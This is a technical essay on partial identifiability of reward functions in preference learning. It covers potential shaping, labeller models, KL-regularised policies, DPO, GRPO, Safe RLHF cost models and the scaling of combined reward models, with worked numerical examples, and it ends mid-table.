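Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, provide a general way to decide whether an ambiguity matters. A data source leaves the reward ambiguous when different rewards would produce the same data. This ambiguity doesn't matter for a given use of the reward, such as training a policy, if any two rewards that would produce the same data would also lead to the same result in that use.

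In the helpfulness and harmlessness example, a single comparison with d = (1, −0.5) puts the weights (2, 1), (3, 3) and (1, −1) in the same group. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of how often labellers choose A over B, since all three weights give 82%, but it matters when choosing between two equally helpful responses, because only (1, −1) favours the less harmless one. The definition of identifiability used so far is the special case in which the weights are used to report some quantity that depends on them.

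Anything we can compute from a data source is at least as ambiguous as the source. If a developer keeps only the majority choice in each comparison and discards the percentages, no later analysis can recover the lost information. Combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if each can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot.

The table gives the main results of Skalse and colleagues for unlimited data. These results assume a known discount factor and, where there is noise, a known temperature. A fragment is any part of a trajectory, and a lottery is a probability distribution over whole trajectories. The reward for a step that can never happen cannot be recovered from any of the data sources.

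| Data | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour that includes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Noisy behaviour | Potential shaping, and any change that preserves the average reward of each action in each state |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
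| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the overall scale, and in some tasks everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |
| Noiseless choices between lotteries | Overall scale, and potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |

The condition in the first row rules out a reward of zero everywhere unless the agent takes every action. The result for noisy behaviour covers Cao and colleagues' agent and a simpler one that chooses each action according to how good it would be if every later action were optimal.

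All of these sources except noiseless comparisons of fragments are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. Shaping therefore does no harm if the only aim is to find such a policy, although it makes the reward hard to interpret.

### Whole trajectories and fragments

When outcomes are random, comparisons of trajectories can reveal differences in reward that an agent's behaviour does not. Suppose a patch works half the time, with a reward of 6 if it works and −2 if it fails. The average reward is 2, so the agent behaves exactly as if the reward were 2 in both cases. A labeller who compares trajectories can see whether the patch worked, so their choices reveal the two rewards separately.

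Comparisons of whole trajectories still cannot reveal shaping, because shaping changes a return only by subtracting the potential of the starting state. Skalse and colleagues allow labellers to compare trajectories with different starting states, so shaping leaves the comparisons unchanged only if all starting states have the same potential. If labellers compare only trajectories with the same starting state, as they do when they compare responses to the same prompt, the potential can differ between starting states.

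Comparing fragments can distinguish more rewards than comparing whole trajectories, because a fragment can stop partway through the task, before the potential has cancelled. Suppose a labeller compares reading the code with answering immediately, and counts only the reward for that step. With the original rewards, the gap is −1 − 2 = −3, so the labeller chooses reading 5% of the time. With the shaped rewards, the gap is 8 − 2 = 6, so the labeller chooses reading 99.8% of the time. With the short-sighted agent's rewards, the figure is 82%. The labeller could make such a comparison at any step, and here it distinguishes three rewards that no comparison of whole trajectories with the same start could.

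The proof that the reward can be recovered exactly compares a single step with an empty fragment. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so the log-odds of choosing the step, multiplied by the temperature, equal its reward. In practice, a labeller would probably never be asked to make this comparison. If the two fragments always have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes no choice probability, so these comparisons cannot determine that constant.

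### Noiseless comparisons and lotteries

Without noise, a comparison shows only which return is higher. In some tasks this is enough to determine the rewards up to scale. Suppose one action has a reward of 1, another has a reward of 1.9, and the discount factor is 0.9. A labeller would be indifferent between taking the second action once and the first action twice, because 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. This indifference fixes the ratio of the two rewards, but other tasks have no such ties.

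*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives an example in which the missing information changes the optimal policy. A safe action has a reward of 0, and a risky action is equally likely to win or lose, where losing has a reward of −10. An error-free labeller prefers winning to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to losing, whether the reward for winning is 9 or 11. But the risky action is better than the safe one only if that reward is more than 10.

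Lotteries solve this problem by letting the labeller choose between the safe outcome and gambles with different chances of winning. If the reward for winning is 11, the labeller is indifferent when the chance of winning is 48%. If the reward is 9, the chance must be 53%. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used this method to measure utility. With noisy comparisons, lotteries are unnecessary because the choice percentages already show the size of each difference.

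### Summed reward or regret

The result for fragments assumes that labellers judge a fragment by the sum of its rewards. This seems doubtful in the coding example, where a labeller who sees the agent reading the code will probably think about the better answer this makes possible. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people instead compare regret, which is how far a fragment's decisions fall short of optimal ones. If there is no randomness, the regret of a single step is the value of the state before it, minus the sum of the step's reward and the discounted value of the state after it. The table uses the original rewards, for which the optimal return from the start is 3.5.

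| Step | Reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | −1 | 3.5 − (−1 + 0.9 × 5) = 0 |
| Answer immediately | 2 | 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 |

A labeller who compares rewards chooses answering immediately 95% of the time, while one who compares regret chooses reading 82% of the time. When the outcome is random, the regret model assumes that people judge the decision and ignore luck, so they would count buying a lottery ticket as a mistake even if it won.

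To compare the two models on real choices, the researchers taught people a delivery game with known rewards in dollars and asked them to choose between short clips of a van. They excluded participants who misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model had a prediction loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. It typically gave the observed choice a probability of about 57%, and the summed-reward model about 54%, so neither predicted individual choices well. Pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward gave more direct evidence. People tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it started, which the summed-reward model cannot explain.

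The paper also proves that regret comparisons always determine which policies are optimal, even without noise. Comparisons based on summed reward can fail to do this for several reasons. In a game that deducts 1 point per step until the player reaches a goal, adding 2 to every reward doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it makes wandering forever better than reaching the goal. Comparisons of single steps also don't determine the discount factor. In the coding task, the agent should read first if the factor is 0.9 but answer immediately if it is 0.5, because reading first then has a return of only −1 + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5.

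These failures do not contradict the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which assumes a known discount factor, noisy choices and fragments of any length. But if people compare fragments by regret, their comparisons leave the same ambiguity as noisy behaviour, even with unlimited data. Shaping changes a state's value and the returns of its actions by the same amount, so regret stays the same. Regret also depends only on the average reward of each action.

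The choice between the models makes no difference when labellers compare two complete responses to one prompt. Both responses start in the same state and end the task, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. The choice could matter when labellers compare single replies in the middle of a conversation. A clarifying question might have a low reward by itself but no regret, because it leads to a better answer later.

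### Shaping and principle weights

Shaping can change the reward at each step separately, whereas a linear reward has only a few weights, which apply to every step. Shaping therefore makes the weights ambiguous only if some change in the weights produces exactly the shaping term. With a linear reward, a trajectory's return is the dot product of the weights and the discounted sum of its principle scores. The difference vector for a pair of trajectories is the difference between their discounted sums, and the span condition applies as before.

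Suppose the coding agent's reward depends on effort, which is 1 for reading the code and 0 otherwise, and on the quality of its answer, which is 5 after reading and 2 without. Weights of (−1, 1) give the original rewards. The difference vector for reading first is (1, 0.9 × 5 − 2), or (1, 2.5). Weights of (1.5, 0) give the same gap of 1.5 and so fit equally well, but they describe an agent that likes effort and does not care about quality. The two rewards differ by potential shaping, with potentials of 2 at the start and 5 after reading.

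An easier bug removes this ambiguity. If the quality is 4 after reading and 3 without it, the difference vector is (1, 0.6). The original weights now give a gap of −0.4, and the alternative weights still give 1.5. No set of potentials can explain the change in weights on both bugs, because the same weights must apply to both.

The ambiguity can persist if one of the principles is a shaping term. Suppose a judge scores each step for progress, measured by the increase in the share of tests that pass. Without discounting, a trajectory's total progress is the final share minus the initial share. If every trajectory for a task starts from the same code and ends with all tests passing, they all have the same total, so comparing whole trajectories cannot determine the weight on progress.

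When a task consists of a single response, the prompt is the starting state and the response ends the task. The shaping term is then −Φ(prompt), which is a prompt-only shift. A change in the weights can produce this shift only if it adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt, as with topic sensitivity or scores that have a fixed total. If each word were a separate step, shaping could move reward between earlier and later words, but the response's total reward would still change only by a prompt-only shift.

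### New environments

Rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another. In the patch example, rewards of 6 for success and −2 for failure had the same average as a reward of 2 in both cases. So do rewards of −10 for success and 14 for failure. Suppose the reward comes from an environment where patches work half the time, but the developer uses it in one where they work 90% of the time:

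| Reward if the patch works | Reward if it fails | Average when 50% work | Average when 90% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −10 | 14 | 2 | −7.6 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments and any value we choose, some reward fits the original behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average reward in the new environment. The theorem applies to any data source that reveals only the average reward of each action, including optimal and noisy behaviour. By the earlier argument, it also applies to regret comparisons. It does not apply to comparisons based on summed reward, because these distinguish between the possible outcomes of an action.

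The theorem also requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, this ambiguity disappears, but shaping can become harmful. Suppose reading the code now fails half the time and ends the task. With the original rewards, reading first has an expected return of −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25, so the agent should answer immediately for a reward of 2. The shaped reward for reading was 8, which included 9 for reaching the state with potential 10. If the agent receives the full 8 even when reading fails, the expected return is 8 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 5.75, and it reads first. If the reward depends on the next state, the agent receives 8 when reading works but only −1 when it fails, so the expected return is 1.25 again. This dependence on the next state is why the result of Ng and colleagues holds in every environment, provided the discount factor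 stays the same.

### Evidence from several environments

The same sensitivity can help identify the reward. Suppose another agent has the same rewards as the original coding agent but a discount factor of 0.5. Its log-odds of reading first are −1 + 0.5 × 5 − 2 = −0.5, so it reads first 38% of the time. The first agent's log-odds are 1.5. The difference of 2 must equal (0.9 − 0.5) times the reward for answering after reading, so that reward is 5, which rules out the other two columns of the shaping table.

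The observer can also infer that the reward for reading is 3 lower than the reward for answering immediately, but can't determine either reward. Adding the same amount to both doesn't change the agent's behavior because the agent never returns to the starting state. A reward shift that depends only on the prompt would be undetectable for the same reason, since a prompt is also a starting state.

In many other tasks, agents do return to earlier states. Cao and colleagues prove that behavior under two discount factors, or in two environments with different transition probabilities, identifies the reward up to a single constant if the two differ enough in their effects. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a similar setting in which a system acts for a person in a series of tasks and receives a demonstration whenever it does something the person would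 not have done. Cao and colleagues report that, with suitably chosen environments, this approach identifies a state-only reward up to scale and a constant. The scale remains unknown because these demonstrations have no noise.

Environments that are too similar cause the same problem as nearly collinear scores. If the two discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, the log-odds would differ by only 0.05. An error of 0.05 in this difference would change the estimated reward for answering after reading by 5, compared with 0.125 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5.

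A single environment can be enough to recover the reward if the task has a fixed number of steps. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim et al., 2021) studies noisy agents in deterministic environments. The agents' behaviour reveals the differences in return between trajectories with the same starting state. Recovering the reward for each step from these differences requires trajectories that combine the steps in sufficiently varied ways, which is another version of the span condition.

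Suppose a mouse has to move between two rooms at every step. The starting room and the number of steps determine how long it spends in each room, so we can't infer from its behaviour which room it prefers. If it could also stay where it was, it could spend longer in the room it preferred, and the preference would become identifiable. Kim and colleagues study environments where every state and action is reachable from every other. They prove that, over a long enough horizon, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the environment does not force the agent into a repeating cycle like the mouse's. They recommend that neuroscientists who study mice in mazes include a place where the animal can remain still. Cao and colleagues extend the result to environments with randomness.

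### A wrong model of behaviour

These results all assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive necessary and sufficient conditions under which an observer with a mistaken model of this process still draws correct conclusions about the reward. Such mistakes are likely because most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, and psychologists have evidence against both assumptions.

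An error of this kind may be undetectable from the data. Suppose the second coding agent's true discount factor is 0.6, so its log-odds of reading first are zero. An observer who assumes 0.5 would calculate a reward of 1.5 / 0.4 = 3.75 for answering after reading, instead of the true 5. The incorrect reward would still fit both agents' behaviour exactly.

Learning the model of behaviour from the same data would not solve the problem. An agent that maximises a reward behaves the same as one that minimises its negative, so the observer needs other evidence that the agent is trying to do well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), cited by Skalse and Abate, proved that such degenerate solutions remain even if the observer favours the simplest combination of reward and model of behaviour.

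## How shifts and rescaling affect the trained policy

Pairwise choices do not determine the reward's overall scale or any shift that depends only on the prompt, but neither need affect a language model trained on that reward. Such shifts do not change which policy is best under the standard training objective, and developers can offset a change of scale by adjusting one training setting. Both can cause problems when the reward is used for other purposes, such as rejecting responses below a threshold or adding two reward models together.

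### The KL-regularised policy

A policy π gives each response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). Training it only to maximise the average reward could lead it to exploit errors in the reward model. Developers therefore penalise it for departing from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. They measure the departure with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own responses. For one prompt, the objective is

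Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, find the best policy by combining the two sums:

−β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)))

If the terms π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) summed to one, this would be −β times a KL divergence. Dividing each term by their total, Z, makes them sum to one and changes the objective only by a constant, β log Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

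π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

For any two responses to the same prompt, Z cancels:

log(π*(A) / π*(B)) = log(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

A shift that depends only on the prompt doesn't change r(A) − r(B), so it has no effect on the policy. Multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. The table applies the formula to the running example, in which A is 1 point more helpful than B and half a point less harmless, and assumes A and B are the only candidates.

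| Fitted weights | Reward gap | β | Probability of A if the reference model gives it 50% | Probability of A if the reference model gives it 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.5 | 1 | 82% | 33% |
| (4, 2) | 3 | 1 | 95% | 69% |
| (4, 2) | 3 | 2 | 82% | 33% |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.75 | 1 | 68% | 19% |

The first, second and last rows could all come from annotators with the same values but different amounts of noise. At a fixed β, noisier annotators produce a policy that stays closer to the reference model. Developers often try several values of β and keep the one that works best, which would correct for a noise level that is the same on every prompt, but not for one that varies between prompts. If annotators were twice as noisy on some prompts, the policy would choose A 68% of the time on those prompts and 82% of the time on the others, even with the same true reward gap.

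### Which changes affect which uses

Developers also use rewards in other ways. Greedy choice picks the candidate with the highest reward. Best-of-n sampling, which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) studies, draws n responses from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits a policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

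The table shows how three kinds of change affect each use. An order-preserving change keeps the ranking of the responses but can stretch some gaps between their rewards more than others.

| Use | Prompt-only shift | Multiplying every reward by c > 0 | Other order-preserving changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Best-of-n sampling | No effect | No effect | No effect |
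| KL-regularised policy | No effect | Same as dividing β by c | Change the policy |
| DPO | No effect | Same as dividing β by c | Change the policy |
| GRPO | No effect | No effect | Change the policy, unless each group has only two responses |

For DPO, we shift or rescale the reward behind the labellers' choices while holding their temperature fixed. If the temperature rises in proportion to the reward, the choices and the policy stay the same.

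Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. This is true for greedy choice and best-of-n sampling. If two responses are equally likely to be sampled, best-of-4 returns the better one 94% of the time, whether the reward gap is 1.5 or 0.01. But Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that two reward models with identical rankings can lead to different KL-regularised policies. Correct ranking is also insufficient for a softer version of best-of-n that picks each sample with probability proportional to e^(r/β). Jiao and colleagues show that this version approaches the KL-regularised policy as n grows.

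Some training data preserves only the ranking of responses. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) considers datasets in which the winner is the best of N responses and the loser is an independent draw from the same model. The fitted reward ranks every pair of responses correctly, but the gap between their rewards depends on their ranks and on N. If there are many possible responses, the fitted gap between the 90th-percentile response and the median response is (N − 1) log(0.9 / 0.5). This is 1.8 for N = 4 and 8.8 for N = 16, however much better the higher-ranked response really is. A developer who trained a KL-regularised policy on this reward would partly set the strength of the penalty by choosing N.

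### Normalising rewards within a group

The scale of the reward does not affect GRPO's normalised values because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If four responses have rewards of 1.5, 0, 0 and 0, the normalised values are 1.73 for the best response and −0.58 for the others. Rewards of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0 give exactly the same values. Dividing by the standard deviation removes any differences in temperature between prompts, but a prompt whose responses are almost equally good can then influence training as much as one whose responses differ greatly.

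*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) points out that in a group of two, the normalised rewards are always 1 and −1 unless the responses tie, so only the order of the original rewards matters. In larger groups, the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards matter too. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 become −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34, so training discourages the middle response. Rewards of 0, 2 and 3 have the same order but become −1.34, 0.27 and 1.07, so training encourages the middle response.

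Vojnovic and Yun also show that GRPO generally converges to a different policy from the KL-regularised one, both because it divides by the standard deviation and because its penalty has a different form. If GRPO used the usual KL divergence as its penalty and only subtracted the mean, it would produce the KL-regularised policy, but that policy would again depend on the scale of the reward.

### DPO and its choice of reward

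Rearranging the formula for the KL-regularised policy expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry choice probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this to fit the policy directly, treating β log(π / π_ref) as the reward. The paper calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a shift that depends only on the prompt, and proves that equivalent rewards give the same choice probabilities and the same KL-regularised policy. It also proves that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π / π_ref), so rewards of this form can represent any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows.

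Among rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, DPO selects the one for which the terms π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) sum to one. Suppose A and B have rewards of 1.5 and 0, β is 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The log of the sum is then 1.01, and subtracting it from both rewards gives DPO's values of 0.49 and −1.01. Original rewards of 101.5 and 100 would give the same values. If the reference model instead gave A a probability of 10%, the same labels would lead to rewards of 1.20 and −0.30. The zero of a DPO reward is therefore a normalisation that depends on the reference model. A positive value means that training made the response more likely, not that the response is good.

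The prompt-only term cancels because the two responses are complete answers to the same prompt. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that it need not cancel when training evaluates individual reasoning steps, where the corresponding term depends on the steps so far and acts like potential shaping.

### When DPO and RLHF agree

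Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means fitting a reward model and then training a policy on it with a KL penalty. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO pursues the same objective only if the reference model is good enough. For a pair in which labellers prefer A, their condition is

log(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) > −(r(A) − r(B)) / β

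Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 10%, the reward gap is 1.5 and β = 1. The left side is then −2.2 and the right side is −1.5, so the condition fails. The KL-regularised policy produces A only 33% of the time, although labellers choose it 82% of the time.

However, the paper's formulas imply that DPO would also reach 33% with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels. The condition actually determines whether the trained policy prefers the same response as the labellers, and when it fails, it fails for both methods. In this example, lowering β below 0.68 would satisfy it. Yang and colleagues instead add constraints that push the policy towards the preferred response.

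RLHF and DPO can also differ because DPO's implicit rewards can grow towards infinity, as Fisch and colleagues (2024, cited by Yang and colleagues) show. Perfectly consistent choices cause the same problem for fitted weights. In RLHF, a penalty on the reward model's outputs would prevent it. The two methods should agree if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data are ample and connect all the responses to each prompt, and both the reward model and the policy are flexible enough to fit the data.

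### Comparing rewards across prompts

Suppose a reward model gives two answers to a tax question rewards of 3 and 1.5, and two answers to a medical question rewards of 0.5 and −1. A developer who keeps only answers with rewards above 1 will keep both tax answers and neither medical answer. The model would fit the preference data equally well if 5 were added to both medical rewards, but the developer would then keep all four answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software agents, standardises Bradley-Terry scores within each task because the scores don't share a scale across tasks.

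When the weights of a linear reward are fully identified, rewards for different prompts are comparable, but only if the reward includes every term that depends on the prompt alone, such as topic sensitivity.

Shifts can also affect audits of a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues measure how much a reward model relies on features such as length by regressing its rewards on them. If prompts that call for long responses have higher offsets, the regression will show a greater reliance on length, even though the offsets don't affect the KL-regularised policy. Lamparth and colleagues avoid this with a centred version of the measure.

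Shifts that don't change the best policy can still affect how easily training finds it. Rafailov and colleagues explain that large reward terms that depend only on the prompt can make reinforcement learning updates noisy and training unstable. Developers often reduce this noise by centring the rewards or subtracting an estimate of the average reward for each prompt.

### Deciding whether a response is good enough

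Best-of-n sampling always returns a response, even if every candidate is bad. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) adds an outside option to the data so that a system can reject them all. Annotators can choose one of the responses or none. Choosing none has a reward of zero, so a response's reward is the log-odds of choosing it over the outside option, and a positive reward means the response is acceptable.

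The table shows two cases with the same reward gap between A and B.

| Reward of A | Reward of B | Annotator chooses A | Annotator chooses B | Annotator rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| −1 | −2.5 | 25% | 6% | 69% |

Annotators choose A about 4.5 times as often as B in both cases, so we could not distinguish the cases using a dataset without the outside option. Rho and Lee generate responses in small batches and stop when one has a high enough reward. In an experiment on generating film reviews, a cautious version of this method accepted 70% fewer unacceptable responses than ordinary best-of-n sampling.

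With this anchor, a reward of zero means "just acceptable for this prompt" rather than a fixed level of quality, because annotators may be stricter about factual questions than about creative writing. Rebalancing the data also moves the zero. Suppose annotators reject every response in 60% of comparisons, and a researcher resamples the data to reduce this to 30%. By Rho and Lee's formula, every reward rises by 1.25, so a response with a true reward of −1 now seems acceptable. Some datasets already contain suitable labels. For example, Rho and Lee note that annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could mark both responses as invalid, although its creators removed these comparisons before training.

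*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead supplements the pairwise data with labels for individual responses, called anchors. In simulations, a model with two anchors recovered both the average reward and its spread better than a similar model without them. This advantage shrank but did not disappear as the anchor labels became noisier.

Rewards can also be measured relative to a reference response. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) replace the reward with log σ(r − r_ref), the log probability that a response beats the reference. Subtracting r_ref cancels any arbitrary shift in the reward, which would otherwise affect the transformed value. For harmlessness, they use variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they set r_ref to the 85th percentile of rewards among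 the original model's responses to the same prompt.

This transformation preserves the order of the responses but changes the policy. For example, suppose the penalty strength is 1 and two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw reward multiplies the original model's ratio of the better response's probability to the other's by 10. Training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01, so the policy has little incentive to improve responses that are already good.

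### Constraints and the zero of a cost model

To find the most helpful policy whose responses are harmless enough, *Safe RLHF* trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, then maximises average reward subject to a limit on average cost. Pairwise labels alone could not establish whether a policy meets that limit, because subtracting 10 from every cost would leave the pairwise probabilities unchanged but could make every policy appear to meet it.

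The *Safe RLHF* researchers therefore asked crowdworkers to label each response as safe or unsafe, as well as comparing responses for harmfulness. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The cost model's training objective contains both kinds of label:

log σ(C(more harmful response) − C(less harmful response)) + log σ(s₁C₁) + log σ(s₂C₂)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two responses, and s is 1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. Each safety label works like a comparison with an imaginary response of cost zero, on the boundary between safe and unsafe. The log-odds of an unsafe label therefore equal the response's cost, so adding a constant to every cost now changes the likelihood of the labels.

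| Costs of two responses | Probability of judging the first more harmful | Probabilities of unsafe labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −0.5 | 82% | 73% and 38% |
| 3 and 1.5 | 82% | 95% and 82% |

During training, the policy maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. The method raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. If λ were fixed, a shift in the cost that depends only on the prompt would cancel as usual, but here the shift changes the average cost and therefore λ.

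The scale of the cost doesn't matter if the limit is zero. If every cost doubles, the same policies stay within the limit and λ halves. With any other limit, the developer would have to double the limit too. Other changes that preserve the order of the costs can matter whatever the limit is, because the limit applies to the average cost. If half the responses have a cost of 2 and half a cost of −3, the average is −0.5, so the policy satisfies a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation", because very safe responses make up for harmful ones.

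*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the cost model for giving the less safe of two harmless responses a higher cost. This is an error only if the comparison pushes the higher cost above zero. The paper argues that this can happen because k responses provide k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels. Eight responses, for example, provide 28 comparisons and 8 labels. The imbalance may be less serious than it appears, since the training objective repeats a response's safety label in every pair that contains it.

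Some other work sets a threshold of zero with less support from the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) treats responses with positive costs as harmful, but trains its cost model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry objective and omits extra terms from *Safe RLHF*. If the omitted terms include the safety labels, the data don't determine where zero lies, and a statistical guarantee about the average cost would not be a guarantee about harm. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy used during training to satisfy the constraints, and collects absolute judgements of harmlessness as well as comparisons.

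### Adding separately trained reward models

Another way to combine helpfulness and harmlessness is to train a reward model on each and add their outputs. Prompt-only shifts don't affect the trained policy, because the sum of two such shifts is also a prompt-only shift. But each model has its own unidentified scale, and a single β can't correct for both.

Suppose everyone has true weights of (2, 1) on helpfulness and harmlessness, and response A is 1 point more helpful than response B but 1.5 points less harmless. The true reward gap is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 in favour of A. A different group of annotators labels each of the two datasets, and halving a group's temperature doubles the reward fitted to its choices. The table shows the combined reward gap and the probability of A under the KL-regularised policy, with equal reference probabilities and β = 1.

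| Temperature of helpfulness annotators | Temperature of harmlessness annotators | Combined reward gap | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 73% |

More consistent harmlessness annotators therefore make the policy more cautious, even though nobody's values have changed. Doubling β in the last row would restore the first row's 62%, but no value of β could make the policy in the second row favour A.

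Even knowing both temperatures would not justify adding the two reward models. If annotators judge helpfulness in one dataset and harmlessness in the other, nobody ever chooses between helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding the models gives equal value to a helpfulness difference and a harmlessness difference if annotators notice each 82% of the time, even though people may care more about one than the other.

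Rewards from different sources can have very different scales. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines grading criteria that score 0 or 1 with the unbounded outputs of a reward model. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards before normalising them, which removes any scale factor they share but not the ratio between their scales. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling the individual rewards can change which responses GRPO favours.

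*MO-GRPO* and *GDPO* (2026) therefore normalise each reward within the group before adding them. The Quark method also normalises each reward separately, but it uses averages and standard deviations from the model before this training, so that the scales don't drift as the policy changes. These methods make the result independent of the original units and temperatures, but the trade-off between principles is still arbitrary because it now depends on how much the responses happen to vary. Suppose a group contains two responses, one much more helpful and the other very slightly more harmless. Normalising within the group gives the better response on each principle a reward of 1 and the worse one −1, so the two principles cancel exactly.

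Wang and colleagues add their transformed rewards instead. If judgements of the two principles are independent for a given response, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference on both. They compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on each principle with one that beats it 45% of the time on one principle and 99% on the other. The raw rewards have the same sum, so training on them does not favour either response. Training on the transformed rewards multiplies the ratio of the balanced response's probability to the other's by 1.8. On Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, adding transformed rewards improved helpfulness and harmlessness together more than adding raw rewards did, at every KL divergence tested.

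This gives the sum a clear meaning, but the trade-off still depends on how noisy the annotators are. Doubling every annotator's temperature would move all the probabilities towards one half, which would lower the factor from 1.8 to 1.3.

A hand-set penalty has the same problem as a second reward model. For example, Lamparth and colleagues subtract 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. If the annotators had been twice as noisy, the fitted rewards would have been half as large, and the same penalty would have counted twice as much relative to quality.

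## When collinear principles come apart in the trained policy

Adjusting β can offset a change in the reward's scale, but it cannot correct for collinear principle scores. If helpfulness and harmlessness traded off at the same rate in every training comparison, many sets of weights fit the choices equally well. The trained policy can produce responses that trade them off at a different rate, and those sets of weights may then produce different rankings of the responses.

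### The span condition for policies

Under the KL-regularised policy, the log-odds of one response over another equal the reference model's log-odds plus w · d / β, where d is their difference vector. Let n be an unidentified direction, which is orthogonal to every difference vector in the training data. Adding n to the weights changes the policy's log-odds by n · d / β, which is zero if d lies in the span of the training difference vectors.

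If, for every prompt, the difference vectors between the responses the policy could produce all lie in the span of the difference vectors in the preference data, then every weight vector in the identified set leads to the same policy. If some pair has a difference vector outside that span, at least one unidentified direction changes the policy's log-odds for that pair. A greedy policy might still make the same choice after a small change in the weights, but a large enough change would reverse it.

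Some ambiguities, such as the weight on topic sensitivity or the division of weight between two principles that the judge always scores identically, are harmless whatever the policy produces. Others depend on which responses were in the dataset. If no training response cited a source, the data don't determine the weight on citing sources, but that weight has no effect until the policy can produce a response that cites one.

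### A reversal in the running example

Suppose the true weights on helpfulness and harmlessness are (2, 1), and every training difference vector is a multiple of (1, −0.5). Response C is 1 point more helpful than response B and 1.2 points less harmless, so d = (1, −1.2). The table shows four sets of weights that fit the training data equally well. The last column assumes that β = 1, that B and C are the only candidates, and that the reference model gives them equal probabilities.

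| Weights | Reward gap for a training pair, (1, −0.5) | Reward gap for the new pair, (1, −1.2) | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
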